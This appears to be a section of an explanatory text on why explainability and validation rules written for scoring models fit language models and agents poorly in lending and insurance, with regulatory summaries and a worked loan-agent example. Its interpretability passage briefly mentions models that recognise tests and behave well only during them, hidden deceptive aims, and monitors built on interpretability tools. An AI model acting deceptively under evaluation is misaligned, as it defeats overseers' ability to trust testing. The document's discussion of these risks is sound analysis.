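The bank's loan model only takes a few facts about an applicant and returns a score. Banks also use language models, which can read payslips, answer customers and draft letters. Some use *agents*, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, opening files and using other software. Lawmakers and supervisors wrote most of the requirements described so far with scoring models in mind, and several are hard to apply to language models or agents.

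### Why requirements for scoring models fit badly

Validators check a model against its intended use, but a language model has many uses. A bank that has shown that its model reads payslips accurately still knows very little about whether the model gives sound advice on debt. The bank therefore has to validate each use separately, and it needs a way to notice when staff start using the model for something new.

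A language model can also give different answers to the same application on different runs, because it calculates a probability for each possible next word and the software usually picks at random among the likely ones. This makes counterfactuals harder to check. With the thousand decision trees, the bank could run the altered application once and know the answer. Suppose a language model refuses the original application in 70 of 100 runs, and in 20 of 100 when the debts are £15,000. With 100 runs of each, both percentages are uncertain by 8 or 9 points. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that lower debts would have made approval much more likely, but not that they would have guaranteed it. It would also have to admit that an identical application had roughly a 30% chance of approval.

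Setting the software to always choose the most probable word removes most of this variation. But small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can still change an answer, and the developer may update the model without involving the bank.

Many tasks have no single correct answer to test against. A validator can compare risk scores with repayments, but there are many good ways to summarize a loan file. Testers can partly get around this by checking specific points, such as whether the summary mentions the missed payment and whether every figure in it appears in the file. Somebody still has to decide what a good summary must contain, and two banks may decide differently.

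The bank usually did not build the model either, a problem already familiar from bought-in scores. In SR 26-2, the US guidance of April 2026, the Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledge that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methodology, but still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and keep checking its results. The vendor of a secret points table could explain any score if a court ordered it to, whereas the developer of a language model has every number inside the model and still can't tell from them why it refused an applicant. A tougher contract would get the bank more information, but not an explanation that the developer doesn't have.

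Agents add another difficulty because their results depend on many steps. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, points out that the old US guidance dealt with individual models, each with an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents work on one process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and mistakes spread. If a task has ten steps and each is right 98% of the time, all ten are right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), assuming that the steps fail independently and that no later step catches an earlier mistake. Agents can sometimes correct themselves, so the true figure may be higher. Still, a validator who tested each step separately would see ten good results and could easily miss the problem.

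### What rule-makers have asked for so far

The US supervisors left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. In its bulletin on the guidance, the OCC (2026) said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request helps the agencies gather views before deciding whether to act, and imposes no rules (The Daily Record, 2026). The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

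Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for an assessment of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). According to an opinion piece in American Banker, although the old framework fitted language models badly, removing it before anything replaces it is a risk. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents, and the bank must be able to answer.

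Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, described a guide from the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. The guide gives examiners questions, documents and risk tiers to use.

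The most detailed US text so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's examiners dated 4 November. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that people used to call artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary chatbots. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and it covers activities such as credit decisions.

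It has sixteen components, including one for testing and one for documentation and auditability, but none specifically for explainability. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), does list explainability as one of several factors that a bank may consider when it rates the risk of a use. Other factors include whether anyone can reverse the decision and how much the system does by itself.

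Most of the framework concerns what an agent may do. Before deployment, a bank may record what the agent is and is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person has to review its work or suspend it. The OCC distinguishes *human-in-the-loop* control, where a person approves an output before anyone uses it, from *human-on-the-loop* control, where a person watches the system and can step in. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The bank may also adjust how often it validates a system and how independent the validators are, to allow for random variation in the outputs and ongoing vendor updates to the model.

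The framework sets no enforceable standards. However, Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's legal obligations stay the same when it uses these systems, even though their opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. So if an agent refuses a loan in the United States, the lender still owes the applicant specific and accurate reasons under Regulation B.

In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, consulted on a single set of guidelines for financial institutions' use of all kinds of AI, expressly including generative AI and agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the institution relies on it, and apply controls in proportion. These controls include explainability, testing, human oversight, monitoring and checks on outside suppliers. Institutions could not treat generative AI as exempt, but they would decide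 for themselves how much explanation each use needs.

The European Union puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the AI Act. The transparency chapter contains a *Model Documentation Form*, in which developers record the model's versions and release dates, its architecture and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence and its intended uses. They also describe how they trained the model, where the data came from and how they filtered it, and how much computing power and energy they used.

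The form marks who should receive each item. A bank that builds a loan agent on the model would receive what it needs to integrate the model and understand its limits. The energy figures go to the authorities on request. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and test for severe risks, and a separate chapter of the code sets out these duties.

Even a fully completed form would not help anyone explain why a particular loan was refused. Like the OCC and MAS, the EU mostly asks for records, tests and controls at this level, and leaves reasons for individual outputs to the laws on particular decisions. This division is sensible because the model's developer can't know that a bank will use the model to judge borrowers, and most of the model's outputs affect nobody's rights. But it leaves the legal duty to give reasons with the bank, which knows less than the developer about how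 the model works.

### The same model in two jobs

The OCC suggests rating a system's risk by the potential consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it, not necessarily by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

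An insurer might use a language model to draft letters to customers, and later let the same model decide their water damage claims. The table compares both uses with simple software that does the same jobs.

| | Drafts letters that a person checks | Decides claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The insurer checks the template once | The insurer can state the exact rule to each claimant, and should test how often it rejects valid claims |
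| Language model | Staff compare each letter with the file, and nobody needs to know why the model preferred one phrase to another | Claimants need true reasons, and the insurer needs error rates, logs and a way for people to appeal, but the model may be unable to supply the reasons |

Systems lower in the table are harder to explain, and explanation matters more further to the right. A requirement on all "language models" would burden the letter-writing and would not cover the fixed rule that wrongly rejects claims. Rating systems by their consequences also avoids the problem that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues noticed in banking, where the least explainable models face the strictest requirements.

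A letter refusing an insurance claim is itself an explanation. If staff tell the model only that the insurer has rejected the claim, the model may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The insurer should give the model the recorded reasons and check that the letter contains no others. It should also monitor how much checking staff actually do, because someone who approves 300 drafts a day may stop reading them, which would leave the system unsupervised even with no change to the software.

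### A loan application handled by an agent

Now suppose the bank gives loan applications to an agent. The applicant owes £20,000, as before, but this time earns £46,000, of which £30,000 comes from a main job and £16,000 from a second one. The application goes through four steps:

1. A document reader, which the bank buys from one company, turns the payslips and statements into figures. It overlooks the second job and records an income of £30,000.
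2. The agent sends the figures to another company's scoring service, which returns a score of 70.
3. The bank refuses anyone who scores 60 or more unless the file shows a good reason for an exception. The language model reads the file, including a letter from the applicant, and finds no such reason.
4. The agent refuses the loan and writes that the main reasons were low income and high debt.

With the correct income, the score would have been 30 and the bank would have approved the loan. Yet every explanation could be faithful. The scoring company can correctly report that low income and high debt raised the score, and the language model may correctly report that it relied on the score. Neither reveals that the software misread the payslips. If the letter included the figures, such as "we recorded your income as £30,000", the applicant could spot the mistake.

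*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines explainability so that the system giving an explanation need not be the system it explains. In the paper's example, a man fails to get a drink from a smart coffee machine, and an app on his phone later notifies him about it. Likewise, the agent's letter describes a score that another company's software produced. If the scoring service returns only the number 70, anything the letter says about debt is the language model's guess.

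Each party can explain a different part of the refusal.

| Party | What it could explain | What it could not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader's vendor | Which page each figure came from, and how certain the software was | What the bank did with the figures |
| Scoring vendor | Which inputs raised the score, if its model is readable or it has a method that passes tests | Whether the inputs were true |
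| Language model's developer | How it trained and tested the model, and what the model is suitable for | Why the model saw no reason for an exception |
| Bank | Its lending policy, the order of the steps, what the agent could see and who approved the result | How its vendors' software works, beyond what they disclose |

Nobody can put these parts together afterwards unless the bank kept them. To investigate a complaint, it would need a log of:

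- the original documents, and the figures that the reader took from them
- the exact data the agent sent to the scoring service, and everything the service returned, including the version of its model
- the full text that the language model received, including the bank's instructions, the lending policy in force that day and any notes in the file
- the language model's version and settings, and everything it wrote
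- each action the agent took, in order, with the time
- any change or approval by a member of staff, and the letter that the bank sent

The OCC's framework likewise suggests that banks manage the data these systems create, such as prompts, outputs and logs, as well as the data that goes in. These logs hold a lot of private information, so the bank also has to decide who can see them and when to delete them. Keeping logs doesn't make anyone responsible, however. American Banker's opinion piece asks whether a bank could name an individual, rather than a committee, who answers for each agent in its critical processes.

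An investigator could use this log to find the misread payslip in minutes, but could not find out why the language model found no reason for an exception. The model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, and some developers show customers only a summary of that reasoning. The bank could repeat the third step 100 times with the applicant's letter and 100 times without it to see how much the letter usually matters, but this wouldn't show what happened in the run that led to the refusal. The bank can't run this test if the developer has withdrawn the version of the model it used.

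This gap matters most if the model treats people unequally. For example, it might grant exceptions more often to applicants who write fluently. Comparing exception rates between groups of applicants could reveal this, but no single refusal letter would. The bank could remove the gap by giving the model less to decide. The language model would read the documents and point out possible exceptions, the points table would set the score, and a loan officer would rule on the exceptions and record the reasons. Decisions would be slower, but the bank could then accurately explain every step that counted against the applicant, except how the software read the documents, and the applicant can check the figures it took from them.

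### Looking inside the model

Some researchers would rather explain the unexplained step by studying what happens inside the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, argued for this in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers train language models instead of programming them line by line, so they can't look up why a model chose one word over another. Amodei considers it unacceptable for people to remain this ignorant about systems that will be central to the economy and highly autonomous.

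Amodei's argument gets stronger as models become more capable. A person can check a drafted letter, but not every action of an agent that works for days. Testing is also less useful if a model can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Examining the model's internals would provide evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour. Amodei also mentions that opacity rules out language models for some uses, such as mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation. Anthropic would profit from entering those markets, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

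Researchers have made some progress by looking for *features*, patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million of them in one medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. A list that long doesn't explain a decision until someone works out which features contributed to it. Amodei compared the long-term aim to a brain scan for AI, and said Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

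People may need such a scan and still not get one in time. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied a month later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that the tools miss too much to prove that a model has no hidden aims, and that developers should use them as one layer of protection among several. On this view, a tool is worth having if it helps with a particular task more than simpler methods do, even if it doesn't explain the whole model.

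Both companies' interpretability teams have since moved in this direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to methods it could test on practical safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

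This is strong evidence against requiring a full account of a language model's internals at present, because it comes from two companies that have invested heavily in producing one. It doesn't refute Amodei's claim that such an account would be valuable. If he is right about the danger, not having one is a reason to limit what the most capable agents may do without supervision.

A tool that catches only some problems could still help the bank. Suppose a branch manager's note improperly influences the language model in 20 of every 1,000 applications. Suppose also that a tool that turns the model's internal activity into text flags 15 of those 20, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49 applications. Staff would review 64 files instead of 1,000 and find three quarters of the problems. The bank could measure the tool's detection and false alarm rates in advance by planting notes in test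 files.

Using the same tool to supply reasons for refusal letters would be a mistake, because more than three quarters of its flags would be false. The translated text is a post-hoc explanation, so it can be fluent and wrong. If the bank already suspects an influence, removing the note and running the application again is simpler and more reliable. The tool is most useful for finding influences that nobody thought to test for, which the bank can then confirm by changing the input.
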